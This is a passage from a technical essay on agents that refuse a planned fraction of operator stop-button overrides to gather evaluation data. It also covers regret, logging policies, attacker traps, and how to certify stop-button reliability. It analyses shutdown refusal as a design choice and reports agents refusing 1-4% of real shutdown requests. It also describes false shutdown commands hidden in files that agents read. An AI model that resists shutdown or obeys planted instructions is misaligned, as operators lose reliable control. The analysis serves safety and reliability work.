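Regret is calculated from the reward function, so it doesn't count any harm that the reward function leaves out. Under the warehouse robot's reward function, each refusal in the rain reduces its regret, so an algorithm that minimised regret would refuse as often as it could. The company therefore has to measure harm separately, including the cost of repairs and the danger to people nearby.

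Expected regret also doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. A thousand refusals that each lose 0.3 have the same expected regret as a thousand that lose nothing except for a 30% chance that one of them loses 1,000. In the pricing paper, Simchi-Levi and Wang warn that expected regret may be a poor guide when a company can run an experiment only once. They show that their pricing design can make very large losses less likely in exchange for higher expected regret.

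In their pricing model, large losses come mainly from misjudging how customers respond to price, so a better estimate makes such losses less likely. This doesn't hold for a programming agent that might delete a database, because a single refusal can cause damage that an accurate estimate of the average won't undo. Much of the theory also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which doesn't allow for one disaster that outweighs a thousand good results.

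Some harm doesn't appear in the experiment's results. Li and colleagues describe how Amazon randomly varied DVD prices in 2000 to learn how demand responded. When customers found out, they accused the company of price discrimination and trusted it less. The revenue lost on each sale would not have included that loss of trust. Similarly, an operator who learns that the stop button is designed to fail sometimes may stop relying on it, or may unplug the machine instead. Li and colleagues also note that a good average can hide groups who are worse off. For example, if most planned refusals fall on one customer's jobs, that customer bears most of the harm.

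### Getting more from each refusal

The company can reduce the number of refusals by carefully choosing what the agent does after it refuses. This is a logging policy design problem.

In one simulation, Douglas and colleagues evaluated a policy that recommended ten of the 10,000 items on a website. Their estimate was as accurate with 1,000 observations from a logging policy that chose among the ten most promising items, according to noisy predictions, as it was with 100,000 observations of uniformly random choices. An agent that acts at random after refusing would likewise waste most of its refusals on courses of action that nobody intends to use.

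An experimenter who knows nothing about the rewards or the policy to be evaluated does best in the worst case by giving every action the same probability. For an override, that would mean refusing half the time. A company can do much better because it knows which policy it wants to evaluate.

The best probabilities also depend on the estimator. For importance weighting, Douglas and colleagues prove that each action's probability should be proportional to its probability under the target policy times the square root of its average reward. Suppose that after a refusal, the target policy finishes the current step half the time and starts a new plan the other half, and that 90% of jobs pass after finishing the step and 40% after starting a new plan. The best probabilities are then 60% for finishing the step and 40% for starting a new plan.

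But an analyst who averages each action's results separately should divide refusals in proportion to each action's standard deviation instead of the square root of its reward. This rule is called Neyman allocation. The standard deviations are 0.30 for finishing the step and 0.49 for starting a new plan, so they should get 38% and 62% of refusals. Neyman allocation uses refusals more efficiently because it doesn't have to compensate for the extra error from weighting. It also assigns more refusals to starting a new plan, which fails more often, so the company may prefer to adjust the split to account for harm.

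Both rules rely on predictions that the company may not trust. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy predictions directly makes the final estimate less accurate, and recommend first moving the predictions towards the average over all actions. When the company plans to evaluate several policies with the same log, the researchers recommend probabilities that cover all the policies instead of favouring one.

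### Attackers and predictable agents

An agent that always does what looks best is easy to predict, and an attacker can exploit this. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car that gets its traffic reports by radio. An attacker could fake traffic jams to steer the car onto a small forest road and ambush it. If the car sometimes picked another reasonable route at random, the attacker couldn't be sure where it would go.

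Åslund and colleagues also give an example in which an operator can interrupt the agent in one state but not in another, and an attacker makes the second look like the first. The agent's usual best action then keeps it trapped with very low rewards, and the operator can't interrupt it. An agent that takes a different action 5% of the time, and escapes when it does, has about a 5% chance of still being trapped after 60 steps. But it also takes a worse action 5% of the time when nobody is attacking it. They call this a trade-off between following the best policy in the long run and escaping from an attacker's trap.

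In their design, the lasting randomness applies only when nobody interrupts the agent, and the probability of obeying an interruption still rises to 1, so the design doesn't support a permanent refusal rate. They also exclude unsafe actions, such as driving off a cliff, from the random choices. If every action keeps some chance of selection in ordinary behaviour, the agent will still try every action infinitely often when the refusal rate falls in proportion to 1/n. As with any 1/n schedule, though, the refusals soon become too rare for an accurate estimate.

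A more direct attack is to fake the override. Biyani and colleagues hid false shutdown requests, with no signature to check, in files and query results that agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. The models that were best at obeying genuine requests were the easiest to stop with a false one. Lowering ε may therefore make an agent easier for attackers to stop, so the designer also needs to give the agent a way to verify who sent the signal.

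### Certifying the stop button

A customer or regulator may want evidence that the stop button works. Planned refusals and unplanned failures both lower failsafe reliability, since both leave the agent running. But the company can switch off only the planned refusals, so it should report the two separately.

Suppose the company plans to refuse 0.1% of overrides, and its log of n = 100,000 overrides contains 100 refusals. If the log includes every random draw and shows that all 100 refusals were planned, there were no unplanned refusals. By the rule of three, the rate of unplanned refusals is then below about 3/n, or 0.003%, with 95% confidence. Adding the planned 0.1% gives a total refusal rate of at most about 0.103%.

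If the log doesn't distinguish planned refusals from unplanned failures, the company has only a count of 100 refusals. The 95% upper limit on the total rate is then about 118/n, or 0.118%, which is only slightly higher than 0.103%. But even if the company is sure that planned refusals happen at exactly 0.1%, it can only say that unplanned failures are below about 18/n, or 0.018%, which is six times the limit from the better log. If it isn't sure, all 100 refusals might have been unplanned.

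The difference grows when the company wants to certify a low rate. To show that unplanned failures happen less than 0.01% of the time, it needs about 30,000 overrides with no unplanned failure if it records the draws. If it doesn't record them, and the total number of refusals is what it expected, it needs about 300,000 overrides.

Certificates have the same limits as other estimates. If only the last 50,000 overrides are relevant, even a perfect record can't show that the failure rate is below 0.006%. If a tenth of 100,000 overrides are serious, a perfect record on those shows only that the agent fails to obey less than 0.03% of serious overrides. The company can add test overrides to enlarge these samples, if the agent treats the tests like real overrides.

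Unplanned failures also limit how many planned refusals the company can make. If it promises a total refusal rate of at most 0.1% and unplanned failures take up 0.04%, it has 0.06% left for planned refusals. Over 50,000 relevant overrides, that allows 30 planned refusals, which give a standard error of 0.09. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, current language-model agents refused roughly 1% to 4% of shutdown requests overall, depending on the type of task. At those rates, unplanned failures alone would be at least eight times the 0.1% limit, so the company could not add any planned refusals.
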